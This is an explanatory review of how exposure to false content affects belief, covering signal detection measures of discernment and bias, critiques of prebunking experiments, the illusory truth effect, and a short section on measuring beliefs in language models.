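# When exposure to false content trains discernment and when it persuades

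## How belief, suspicion and discrimination are measured

Showing people false material on purpose is a common way of teaching them to resist it. Fact-checkers repeat a rumour to refute it. Prebunking, also called psychological inoculation, warns people about misleading content and gives them a weakened, refuted example before they meet the real thing, sometimes in an online game. Detection courses mix fake images with real ones and ask learners to sort them. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, collect attempts to make a model misbehave into red-teaming datasets and train later models on them. This exposure sometimes teaches the difference between true and false, but it can also spread the false material or leave people suspicious of everything. An experiment needs the right measurements to tell these outcomes apart.

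Suppose a lesson on misinformation includes the invented headline "University study: raw onion in your socks cures flu overnight". Ana notices that the story names no university or researcher, and from then on she looks for those details. Ben forgets the lesson but remembers the claim, and a month later it sounds familiar and he believes it. Carla decides that most health news is false and stops believing any of it.

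Suppose all three now rate how believable they find a page of new false health headlines. Ana's and Carla's ratings have both fallen since the lesson. False headlines alone can't distinguish the two women, because that requires knowing how they rate true ones. Any effect on Ben can be detected only if the test includes the onion story itself and a comparison group that never saw the story also rates it.

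Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, object on these grounds to studies that collect ratings of false items alone. They add that Carla's reaction is itself harmful. Someone who rejects accurate reports about a vaccine often ends up with a false belief about it, and since true news is far more common than false news, general doubt falls mostly on true items. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They found that these interventions made people less likely to believe false claims but also more sceptical.

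### Signal detection theory

The standard tool for separating Ana from Carla is signal detection theory. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford traces it to studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or static. An operator can catch more aircraft by reading the screen better or by calling more blips aircraft. The theory measures these two things separately.

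Signal detection theory, applied to headlines, uses two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of true headlines that a person calls true, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of false headlines that the person calls true. The theory assumes that each headline seems more or less true to the reader, and that these impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for false headlines and one, with a higher average, for true headlines. The reader sets a threshold and calls every headline above it true.

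The function z turns a proportion into a distance. On a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, z(p) is the point with a share p of the curve to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.841) is about 1, z(0.977) is about 2, and proportions below one half give negative values. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, give the two formulas:

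d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The first, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It measures discrimination, the ability to tell true items from false ones, which much of the literature calls discernment. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the reader is guessing. The second, c, is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between the curves. It measures response bias, the general tendency to call items true or to call them false whatever they are. Positive values mean suspicion, negative values credulity. (Some authors, Stafford among them, treat the false item as the thing to detect. That leaves d′ unchanged and flips the sign of c.)

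The table shows a reader before and after a training session, using invented but realistic numbers. The last two rows apply her answers to 1,000 items, of which 950 are true.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| H, true items called true | 0.977 | 0.841 |
| F, false items called true | 0.816 | 0.460 |
| Difference score, H − F | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| z(H) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| z(F) | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| d′ | 1.1 | 1.1 |
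| c | −1.45 | −0.45 |
| True items believed, of 950 | 928 | 799 |
| False items believed, of 50 | 41 | 23 |

After the course, the student's d′ is unchanged, so she is no better at telling true headlines from false ones. She has become less willing to call any headline true, which nearly halved her belief in false headlines and more than doubled her difference score. Most people would call the course successful based on those two results.

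The difference score rises because of the shape of the curves. When the bar is far to the left, almost all items of both kinds lie above it, so the two proportions cannot differ by much. The difference grows as the bar moves towards the middle, reaches a maximum of about 0.42 for curves this far apart, and shrinks again as the bar moves further right.

Whether the higher bar is good for her depends on what she reads. On a quiz with equal numbers of true and false headlines, her score would rise from 58% to 69% correct. In the stream of 1,000 items, it would fall from 94% to 83%, because she would believe about 18 fewer false items but 129 fewer true ones. She would reject roughly seven more true items for each additional false one, so the higher bar is worthwhile only if believing a falsehood does more than about seven times the harm of rejecting a truth, which may be the case for some subjects.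 Guay and colleagues ask researchers to state such weights before they run the experiment.

### Rating scales and the ROC curve

Most studies ask for a rating, say from 1 (unreliable) to 7 (reliable), and then subtract the mean rating of false items from the mean rating of true ones. The problem shown in the table is worse with this method. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024) compared three hypothetical groups of raters, all with the two curves exactly one standard deviation apart. A group that spreads its answers over the whole scale gets a difference of 0.997, and a more suspicious group gets 1.184. A group that sets its thresholds around the midpoint and answers mostly 1 or 7 gets 2.180, more than double the first figure, only because it favors extreme ratings.

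This puts them at odds with Guay and colleagues, who recommend that subtraction, belief in true items minus belief in false ones, as the main outcome. In the worked example, belief in false items fell by 36 percentage points and belief in true ones by 14, so Guay and colleagues' criterion would count the course as improving discernment. They also ask researchers to look at true and false items separately afterwards, which would reveal the drop in belief in true headlines. Their case for including true items holds up, but their case for using the subtraction as the main outcome does not.

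Higham and colleagues recommend the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve instead. It uses each rating on a scale as a cutoff for calling an item true. Researchers first calculate H and F counting only ratings of 7 as "true", then counting 6 and 7, then 5 to 7, and so on until every rating counts as true and both proportions equal 1. Each cutoff gives one point, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical. If a person is guessing, H equals F at every cutoff, so the points form a straight diagonal. Better discrimination bows the curve away from the diagonal towards the top left corner. Suspicion moves the points along the curve towards the bottom left, and credulity moves them towards the top right.

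The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen true item seems truer than a randomly chosen false one. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. The two points for the reader in the table lie on a single curve with an area of about 0.78. In the three hypothetical groups, the area varied by only 0.019.

The area under the ROC curve also requires weaker assumptions than d′. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) points out that d′ requires two bell curves of equal width. If one is wider, shifting the response threshold is enough to change d′.

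Neither method can show why response bias has changed. Carla may demand more evidence than before, or her standards may be the same while every headline, true or false, feels less true to her. Either change would produce the same H and F.

### What the measures pick up in practice

The two quantities often change together, which is one reason to report both. Batailler and colleagues reanalysed two earlier sets of experiments. In one, people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were better at telling real headlines from fake. They were also somewhat readier to call any headline fake, though this appeared in only one of that set's two studies and in the pooled data. In the other set, as in Ben's case, people called more headlines real, whether true or false, when they had seen them before. They also became worse at telling real headlines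 from fake, again in only one of the two studies and in the pooled data.

Most participants in experiments start out less credulous than the reader in the worked example. Pfänder and Altay, in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 303 results from 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap, and they were better at rating false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32. Pfänder and Altay had to work from mean ratings, which have the weakness just described, but where they had the raw data, their main findings also held for d′ and c. If they are right, most people already err towards suspicion, and a course that only adds suspicion pushes them further that way.

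Results also depend on what researchers ask participants. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng describe a study of American Democrats and Republicans who could tell true political claims from false ones quite well when asked to judge their truth. When asked which claims they would share, they did no better than chance, even though they set a higher bar for sharing than for believing. In both tasks they set a lower bar for claims that suited their own side. Averaging c across all claims can hide this difference. A course might make people more suspicious of their opponents' news but no more careful with their own, and only a test that includes both kinds of news would show this.

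Studies that use good measures can still disagree. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that prebunking games raised suspicion without improving discrimination. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, used similar methods and found that discrimination improved without a rise in suspicion. Much therefore depends on how the experiments were designed.

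### What a fair test needs

In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) set out the requirements using the example of Bad News, a much-studied browser game in which the player runs a fake news operation and gains followers by using six manipulation techniques. Researchers usually have people rate headlines, play the game, and rate headlines again.

A change between the two ratings may have nothing to do with the game, because people get tired or get used to judging headlines. A control group helps account for this, but the choice of control matters. In several studies, the control group played Tetris. Tetris players differ from Bad News players in two ways, since they receive no lesson and see no misinformation. Seabrooke and colleagues would prefer a control group that plays a similar game with the same material but without the training. Such a group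 would also show how the false content affects people without the lesson.

The true and false items should be about equally hard to judge. In the first evaluation of Bad News, the researchers wrote the false headlines and took the true ones from major news events. Participants rated the true headlines as close to fully reliable before the game began. Ratings of such well-known facts hardly fall when people become more suspicious in general. The suspicion then shows up almost entirely as lower ratings of false items, which looks like better discrimination, and an ROC curve does not correct for this.

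Researchers also need to vary which set of headlines comes first. Iyengar, Gupta and Priya gave 1,002 people in India one set before the game and a different set after it, always in the same order. Discrimination improved by a moderate 0.45 standard deviations, but the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants, reversed the sets for about half of them (counterbalancing), and found no improvement. Even participants who saw the original order did not improve, so this study does not show that the order produced the earlier result. The headlines had also aged by then, the sample was much smaller, and the source of the earlier result remains unclear.

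Each set in those two studies contained two true headlines and six false ones, so H can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 at any given bar. At 0 or 1, the formula for d′ gives an infinite value unless the analyst applies a correction. Adding participants does not help, since a thousand people's ratings of the same two headlines still reveal little about how they would rate a third. Researchers who pick the headlines can also pick ones that suit the lesson. *Does protection come at a cost* addresses this by using a random sample of real news.

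Last, the test should come some time after the lesson and use new items, because people can answer old ones from memory. An immediate test is itself a round of practice. In two longitudinal studies, with 503 and 673 participants, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues found that the effects of misinformation interventions faded quickly unless participants were tested right afterward (*Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*). An experiment that tests everyone immediately and again a month later may therefore overstate how long the lesson lasts for people who never take a test, so some participants should take only the later test.

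Few studies meet even the basic conditions of having a control group and using different headlines before and after, with the sets counterbalanced. Of the 14 earlier experiments on Bad News that Seabrooke and colleagues list, six had a control group of some kind and two used different, counterbalanced headlines, but none had both.

### Exposure and belief in language models

For a language model, exposure can mean two quite different things, and "belief" needs a definition of its own.

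A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, software runs the model on existing text and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave it. For example, if a training document contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 2%, the penalty is 3.9. If the weights change so that the probability rises to 50%, the penalty falls to 0.7. The penalty depends only on this probability, not on whether the sentence is true. A model can still end up treating true and false sentences differently, because different words tend to come before and after them.

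Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It changes the model's weights, so its effects persist in every later conversation. Developers can apply the penalty to only part of a text, such as the assistant's reply but not the user's request, and this affects what the model learns to produce. In reinforcement learning, another form of training, the model writes its own answers, people or other programs score them, and the software makes high-scoring answers more likely.

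Text in a model's prompt can change its answers without changing its weights. The effect lasts only while the text remains in the prompt, unless the surrounding software saves a note. A model can therefore process the same false claim in a thousand separate prompts and carry nothing over from one to the next. People have no equivalent, so Ben could not read the onion headline without some chance of remembering it.

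Experimenters treat a model as believing a claim to the extent that it answers and acts as if the claim were true, across many kinds of task. This working definition lets them mostly set aside the philosophical question of whether a model has beliefs in the way a person does. They may ask about the claim directly, in several wordings, or ask about something that depends on it without mentioning it. For example, a model that believed Sydney to be Australia's capital should say that the country's parliament meets there, and should send a visitor there to see it. A model that completes one sentence with "Sydney" but gets everything else right has memorised a string of words rather than formed a belief. Experimenters may also argue against the claim to see whether the model gives it up, or make clear that they do not want fiction or role-play. Some train a simple classifier, called a probe, on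 the model's internal activity for statements already known to be true or false, and then apply it to the claim in question. Experimenters have used tests like these on models in which they had planted a false claim by fine-tuning.

The measures used in the human experiments also work for models, with little change. A researcher can give a model a mixed list of true and false statements, count H and F, and compute d′ and c, or treat the probability of the answer "true" as a rating and draw an ROC curve. A model that has learned from fine-tuning to answer "false" to everything will reject every planted falsehood, but it will also reject every true statement, so H and F will both be zero. Behaviour has to be measured separately from judgement, much as sharing is in people, because a model may label an insulting reply as insulting every time and still write one when a user provokes it.

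## Why repeated false claims come to seem true

Ben came to believe the onion headline because it sounded familiar. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. People tend to judge a statement truer if they have seen it before, even though seeing it again gives them no new evidence.

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) reported the first experiment in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. Participants came to three sessions, two weeks apart, and at each one they judged 60 plausible statements on a scale running from certainly false to certainly true. Few college students would have known the right answers. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, give two examples, the true "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" and the false "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" (it is a rodent). Some statements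 appeared in every session and others did not. Ratings moved toward "true" for the repeated statements, whether they were actually true or false, and did not change for the rest.

### The standard experiment

In most later experiments, people first read a list of statements, usually while doing a task unrelated to truth. After a delay, they rate the truth of a second list, in which half the statements are repeated from the first and half are new. The effect is the average rating of the repeated statements minus that of the new ones.

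Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, used this plan to test how long the effect lasts. They asked 77 people in the United Kingdom to rate 240 trivia statements and kept the 128 rated closest to the middle of the scale, half of them true. One of the false ones was "A galactic year takes 2500 terrestrial years". Another 567 people then read 64 of these statements and sorted them by topic, such as geography or sport. The sorting made them read every statement without considering whether it was true.

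Immediately afterwards, participants rated 16 of the statements they had sorted, mixed with 16 new ones, from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). They repeated this a day, a week and a month later, with different statements each time. Statements that were old for some participants were new for others, so the result could not have come from the old statements simply being more believable.

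New statements averaged about 4.1 at every test. Old ones scored 0.68 points higher immediately after the first reading, 0.39 higher after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. Over all four tests, 85% of participants rated the old statements higher on average, compared with about half expected by chance. After a month, the delay in Ben's case, 61% did.

### How large the effect is

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 366 estimates from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Their overall estimate is g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), where g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, with a small correction for sample size.

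Suppose the ratings of old and new statements form two bell curves of equal width, with centres 0.37 standard deviations apart. A randomly chosen rating of an old statement will then be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. The difference in scale points depends on how much ratings vary. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, participants' average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7 on a six-point scale, so a g of 0.37 would be about a quarter of a point.

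The table gives the estimates for different kinds of item and different delays.

| | g | 95% interval | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| True items | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 | 83 |
| False items | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.42 | 81 |
| Test straight after exposure | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 | 135 |
| Test later, within a day | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.43 | 138 |
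| Test after two days to a week | 0.36 | 0.21 to 0.50 | 47 |
| Test after more than a week | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 | 41 |

These figures don't adjust for other differences between the studies. When Ye and colleagues adjusted for them, headlines still showed a smaller effect than statements, and the effect did not differ significantly between true and false items. To explain the smaller effect for headlines, they suggest that experimenters choose trivia for its ambiguity but often don't choose headlines that way, and that the look of a social media post may make readers wary.

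The meta-analysis's adjusted comparisons show no steady decline in the effect as the delay gets longer. The only significant difference is in the opposite direction, with a smaller effect later on the same day than later in the same week. *The Trajectory of Truth* is better evidence on this question because the same people did the same task at all four delays, while the meta-analysis mostly compares different people doing different tasks.

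Publication bias is a concern throughout this literature. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) catalogued the research, and 96% of the studies it covered reported a significant effect. Ye and colleagues found that small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, as would be expected if small studies with weak results went unpublished. They corrected for this by fitting a line that relates each effect to the square of its standard error and taking the value where the error is zero. The figure of 0.37 includes this correction, but the method is less accurate when studies differ as much as these do.

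Missing data are another difficulty. The 2021 map was first planned as a meta-analysis, but too many papers left out the variances. Ye and colleagues filled in the standard deviations for 136 of their 366 estimates. When they tried the lowest and highest values seen in other studies, the overall figure stayed between 0.35 and 0.44. This eases much of the concern about missing data, but unpublished studies could still bias the result. *The Trajectory of Truth* helps with that problem because it was a Registered Report. The journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data, so a null result would have been published too.

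The effect of repetition also varies widely. From the variances that Ye and colleagues report, the underlying effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. So in some set-ups, repetition does nothing or lowers belief. Some of this variation comes from what people do with a statement when they first encounter it and whether anything marks it as false at that point.

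Repetition raises belief in true and false items by roughly similar amounts, so the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F both rise, mainly because response bias shifts towards credulity. Consistent with this, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, found that people leaned towards calling a headline true when they said it was familiar. Their data were 256,337 judgements by 11,561 Americans in 31 headline experiments. This is weaker evidence than an experiment on repetition, since a headline may seem familiar partly because it seems true.

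For headlines, one earlier exposure increases perceived truth by about 0.17 standard deviations, which is also small compared with the difference people already see between true and false news. Pfänder and Altay put that difference at 1.12 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of studies, but a single repetition is clearly not enough to make the average false headline look like a true one.

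### Many repetitions

Ye and colleagues left out studies in which people saw a statement several times before the test, so their figure is for the effect of one earlier exposure. Advertisers and politicians repeat their claims far more often.

Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, asking each time how interesting the statement was. A week later, participants rated the truth of these statements and of new ones. In the first experiment, which ended with 51 people, old statements averaged 4.49 on the six-point scale and new ones 3.76. Belief kept rising with the number of exposures in both experiments, but by less and less, and a logarithmic curve described it better than a straight line:

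rating = a + b × ln(n + 1)

Here n is the number of earlier exposures, a is the rating of a new statement, and b sets how steep the curve is. The rating rises by the same amount every time n + 1 doubles, so the first exposure adds as much as the next two together, or the four after those. Someone who wants people to believe a claim therefore gains more by reaching new people once than by reaching the same people a tenth time.

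Hassan and Barber used only true statements, to avoid giving participants false beliefs. A single repetition makes true and false statements seem truer by about the same amount, so the curve for false ones is probably similar, but they didn't test this.

The older studies they review show a less regular pattern. Arkes and colleagues had people judge statements in six sessions and found a clear rise in perceived truth only between the first and second. A logarithmic curve would look roughly like this in a study too small to detect the later, smaller increases. Koch and Zerback put the sentence "microcredits reduced poverty in emerging nations" into a newspaper interview one, three, five or seven times. Repetition made the sentence seem truer, but readers also took it as an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their belief. People have no reason to suspect a motive behind a list of trivia,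 so the smooth curve may not hold when a speaker keeps repeating one claim.

### Fluency and referential theory

Most psychologists explain the effect by processing fluency, which is how easy a statement feels to take in. Reading a statement once makes it easier to read again. The reader notices the ease but not its cause, and takes it as a sign that the statement is true. This habit is fairly sensible, because most of what people read and hear is true, and a claim that comes up often is more likely to be right than one that nobody else has made.

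If repeated claims seem true because they are easier to process, then other ways of making a statement easier to process should also raise belief. Hassan and Barber cite experiments that support this prediction, in which people gave higher truth ratings to statements in a legible font and to speech that was easy to understand.

If people have merely learned that ease goes with truth, it should also be possible to reverse the effect. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, gave participants a learning phase in which the easier statements tended to be false. Afterwards, they judged easy statements to be less true than hard ones. In another of his experiments, the ease during learning came from strong colour contrast, and the lesson carried over to repetition, so that participants judged statements they had seen before to be less true than new ones. Later experiments by other researchers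 did not find this carry-over. They also found the habit harder to reverse when the learning phase itself used repeated statements, so trust in repetition seems harder to unlearn than trust in clear print.

Referential theory, which Unkelbach and Rom proposed in 2017, holds that a statement seems truer the more memories its parts call up and the better those memories fit together. Hardly anyone has a link in memory between giraffes and the number 425. Reading that a giraffe's gestation period is 425 days creates one, so the next time a person reads the sentence, its parts are already linked in memory.

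If referential theory is right, reading a paraphrase of a claim should also make the claim seem truer, because the paraphrase connects the same things, but reading an incompatible claim made with the same words should not. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.63 for paraphrases and 0.36 for exact repetition, but with only 16 estimates for paraphrases, they could not say that the two differ. The result doesn't favour referential theory over fluency, because a familiar idea may be easier to take in even in new words. The two theories are also compatible, since well-connected memories could make a repeated statement easy to process.

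*The Trajectory of Truth* found that the effect declined over a month, as the fluency account predicts, because ease and familiarity fade. This counts against some psychologists' proposal that people forget where they read a statement and later credit it to a better source, which would make the effect grow with time. The results also count against a refinement of the fluency account, which says that people ignore the feeling of ease when its cause is obvious, for instance when they have just read the same sentence. The effect was largest straight after the first reading, when participants had the best chance of noticing the repetition.

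### Claims that people know to be false

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repeating false claims made them seem truer even to people who knew the correct answer. Researchers had long assumed that repetition works only on people who don't know the answer. The study used claims that contradict common knowledge, like "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", and one experiment also checked afterwards what each participant knew.

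To explain this, they compared two models of how a person reaches an answer. In the knowledge-first model, the reader searches memory and uses the relevant fact if it turns up. Only when the search fails does the ease of the statement matter, and if that doesn't decide it either, the reader guesses. In the fluency-first model, ease comes before the search, and a reader who finds the statement easy enough says "true" without consulting what they know. Let k be the chance of finding the relevant fact, e the chance that ease settles the answer, and u the chance of guessing "true". The probability of calling a false statement true is then:

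knowledge first: (1 − k) × (e + (1 − e) × u)

fluency first: e + (1 − e) × (1 − k) × u

For a true statement, both models give the same probability, 1 − (1 − k)(1 − e)(1 − u). Only false statements can tell them apart. Take invented values of k = 0.6 and u = 0.4, and suppose that repetition raises e from 0 to 0.2:

| | New | Repeated, knowledge first | Repeated, fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements called true | 76% | 81% | 81% |
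| False statements called true | 16% | 21% | 33% |

The gap between true and false stays at 60 percentage points in the knowledge-first column but falls to 48 in the fluency-first column. As Heck and Schmidt point out, the choice of model therefore affects whether we conclude that repetition only shifts response bias or also makes people worse at telling true from false. Batailler and colleagues' reanalysis left the same question open, since discrimination dropped in only one of the two studies.

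The models differ most for claims that almost everyone knows to be false. With k at 0.95, about 2% of people would believe such a claim when it is new. After a repetition, that share would rise to 3% under the knowledge-first model and 22% under the fluency-first model.

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better than the knowledge-first model did. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this. It revised the knowledge-first model to assume that people recall the relevant fact less often for false statements than for true ones. In a reanalysis of seven older datasets, neither model fitted better overall. A new experiment then tested 198 people with statements that each had a true, a plausible false and an implausible false version. Repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25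 for plausible false ones and 0.17 for implausible ones. The revised knowledge-first model fitted these results well, while the fluency-first model fitted them badly.

Their second experiment gave less clear results. Before each statement, 126 students saw either a hint that helped them recall the relevant fact or an irrelevant sentence. The helpful hints made them much better at telling true from false. If knowledge takes priority, the hints might also be expected to shrink the effect of repetition, but they did not. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than its rival, though this time its predictions, too, differed significantly from the data. The evidence now leans towards knowledge coming first when it is clear and easy to recall, but it doesn't support the old assumption that people who know the answer are immune to repetition.

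Researchers have tested absurd claims, such as "The earth is a perfect square," with mixed results. In *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) concluded from a simulation and a preregistered experiment that repetition raises belief in every kind of statement. Ye and colleagues, however, cite studies in which repetition did not reliably raise belief in extremely implausible statements.

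Some of this disagreement may come from the scale, because the same increase in how true claims feel can change people's answers by very different amounts. Suppose repetition makes every claim feel truer by 0.3 standard deviations. If half of people called a claim true before, 62% will afterwards. If only 2% did, the figure rises to 4%, a change that a study of ordinary size could easily miss. The 2025 experiment is consistent with this in one respect, because its effect on implausible claims was small but still above zero. On either interpretation, repeating an absurd claim once persuades few people. Claims that readers cannot check against memory, like Ben's unnamed university study, pose the greater risk.

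### Exposure outside the repetition experiment

In these experiments, people rate many short statements with no argument attached, whereas a misleading article about vaccines may include reasons, anecdotes and perhaps the name of a doctor. In *Impact of Exposure to Health Misinformation on Belief in Health Misinformation*, Schmid and Bauer (2026) combined randomised trials that showed people either health misinformation or something neutral, then measured how far they believed the misinformation. Across 31 estimates from 14 studies, with 18,115 participants, exposure raised belief by g = 0.24 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.38). This means that a randomly chosen person from the exposed group would believe the claim more strongly than one from the control group about 57% of the time.

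Longer pieces of misinformation had an effect of 0.41 (0.27 to 0.55), while shorter statements had an effect of 0.06 (−0.08 to 0.20), which is compatible with no effect. One possible explanation is that people are persuaded by arguments but mostly not by bare assertions. The longer texts may also have differed in topic or quality, because not every trial varied length while keeping the claim the same.

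The figure for short statements looks low beside the 0.37 from repetition experiments, but less surprising beside the 0.17 for headlines, whose interval overlaps with it. The study design may also matter. Old statements feel easy next to new ones in a mixed list, but someone who rates only claims they have already seen has no such contrast. Ye and colleagues had just five estimates from studies that gave old and new statements to separate groups. These averaged 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is too wide to show whether the design matters.

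Much less is known about what people go on to do. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites a review in which misinformation worsened beliefs, attitudes, intentions or similar precursors of behaviour in 49% of studies, but few of those studies measured behaviour itself. The statement also cites research in which media coverage in Italy of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine reduced childhood immunisation. In other research it cites, covering 166 countries, each extra point on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation was associated with a drop of about two percentage points in vaccination from one year to the next. The 166-country finding is only a correlation, and both findings concern sustained exposure of whole populations, which is far more exposure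 than one headline in a lesson.

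## What judgments, labels and warnings do at first exposure

The effect of repetition depends partly on what happens when a person first sees a claim. Someone who reads that onions in socks cure flu may be considering whether the story is funny or whether it is true. A label, the source or a teacher's answer may also show that it is false. Psychologists call this kind of signal a veracity cue. Ye and colleagues compared experiments that differed in these ways.

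| At first exposure | g | 95% interval | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rate the statement's truth | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| People do an unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| People only read or listen | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| A cue indicates that it is true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |
| No cue | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| A cue indicates that it is false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
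| General warning that some items are false | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 | 163 |
| No such warning | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 41 |

A negative g means people found repeated statements less believable than new ones. These rows compare different studies, so other differences between them could explain part of any gap. When Ye and colleagues adjusted for the study features they had recorded, rating truth still reduced the effect by 0.32 compared with an unrelated task, and a false cue reduced it by 0.66 compared with no cue. General warnings made no significant difference.

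### Judging truth on first reading

Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, tested whether judging a statement's truth at first exposure stops repetition from making it more believable. They mixed true statements with falsehoods such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard", which contradict fairly well-known facts. In their first experiment, 103 people rated each statement either for how interesting it was or for how true it was, then rated the truth of old and new statements on a six-point scale. After interest ratings, old falsehoods averaged 2.85 and new ones 2.69. After truth ratings, the averages were 2.69 and 2.74, so the repetition effect disappeared.

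Two later experiments ended with a quiz that showed which facts each student knew. In the one with 68 students and no delay, repetition changed ratings of false statements as follows:

| | After interest ratings | After truth ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Student knew the correct answer | +0.29 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Student did not know it | +0.14 | +0.15 |

Asking "is this true?" helped only when the student had a fact to check the claim against. The experiment with 89 students gave the same pattern after two days. Extra thinking time can't explain the benefit, because it would have helped with the unfamiliar claims too.

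In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) got a different result with claims that nobody could check. They used 120 product claims about fictional brands, and participants saw half of them before the test. In one experiment, 527 people only read the claims, and repetition made the claims seem truer. In the other, 519 people rated the truth of each claim as they read it, and repetition had no significant effect on their later ratings.

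Bell and colleagues considered two explanations. People might remember whether they first judged a claim true or false. Or they might notice that the first list contains claims of mixed reliability and stop treating familiarity as a sign of truth. If the second explanation were right, the make-up of the list should matter. For some participants, 60% of the claims carried an "Advertising" label and 20% a "Study" label, and for others the proportions were reversed. The proportions made no significant difference, which favours the first explanation.

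Tags should also have protected Brashier and colleagues' students from the claims they couldn't check, but they did not, and the disagreement remains unexplained. Most experiments on repetition use trivia that few people can check, so the low average of 0.10 suggests that rating truth often helps even people who lack the relevant knowledge. It protects them less reliably than people who have that knowledge, since a guess they remember may be wrong.

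The effect of repetition also varies among questions that aren't about truth. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* compares two earlier headline experiments and reports that repetition had a larger effect after people rated how funny the headlines were than after they rated how willing they were to share them. The paper suggests that people partly consider whether a headline is true when deciding whether to share it.

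None of this establishes that judging truth helps people tell true statements from false ones. Brashier and colleagues analysed only the false statements. In their second experiment, people who had first rated truth called 49% of falsehoods true, compared with 56% in the interest group. They could have done so because they used their knowledge better, like Ana, or because they were more suspicious in general, like Carla. The quiz results support the first explanation, but ratings of the true statements would have tested it more directly.

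### Labels, sources and feedback

Veracity cues come in several forms. A statement may begin with a qualifier such as "It is unlikely that". The source may give it away, for example when participants learn that everything a female voice reads out is false. Feedback may follow each statement or come at the end of the list. A label simply marks the item as false or disputed. Ye and colleagues explored how the effect of repetition varied with these forms:

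| Cue that the statement is false | Estimate | 95% interval | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback at the end of the list | −1.12 | −1.51 to −0.73 | 7 |
| Feedback after each statement | −0.91 | −1.44 to −0.39 | 2 |
| Unreliable source | −0.73 | −0.95 to −0.50 | 16 |
| Qualifier | −0.57 | −0.87 to −0.29 | 7 |
| Label | 0.04 | −0.29 to 0.38 | 5 |

These numbers are small. A reviewer also pointed out in the published *Peer Review File* that the counts by type add up to 37, while the paper gives a total of about 40 false cues.

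The size of the estimates is also puzzling. Ye and colleagues present them as values of g, but their average, weighted by their counts, is about −0.68. That is far from the −0.18 for false cues as a whole and very close to −0.66, the adjusted difference between false cues and no cue. So the figures probably show how much each cue changed the effect of repetition, not the effect that remained. If so, the 0.04 for labels means that repetition worked about as well with a label as without one. If the figures were the remaining effects, 0.04 would mean that labels had almost abolished the effect of repetition.

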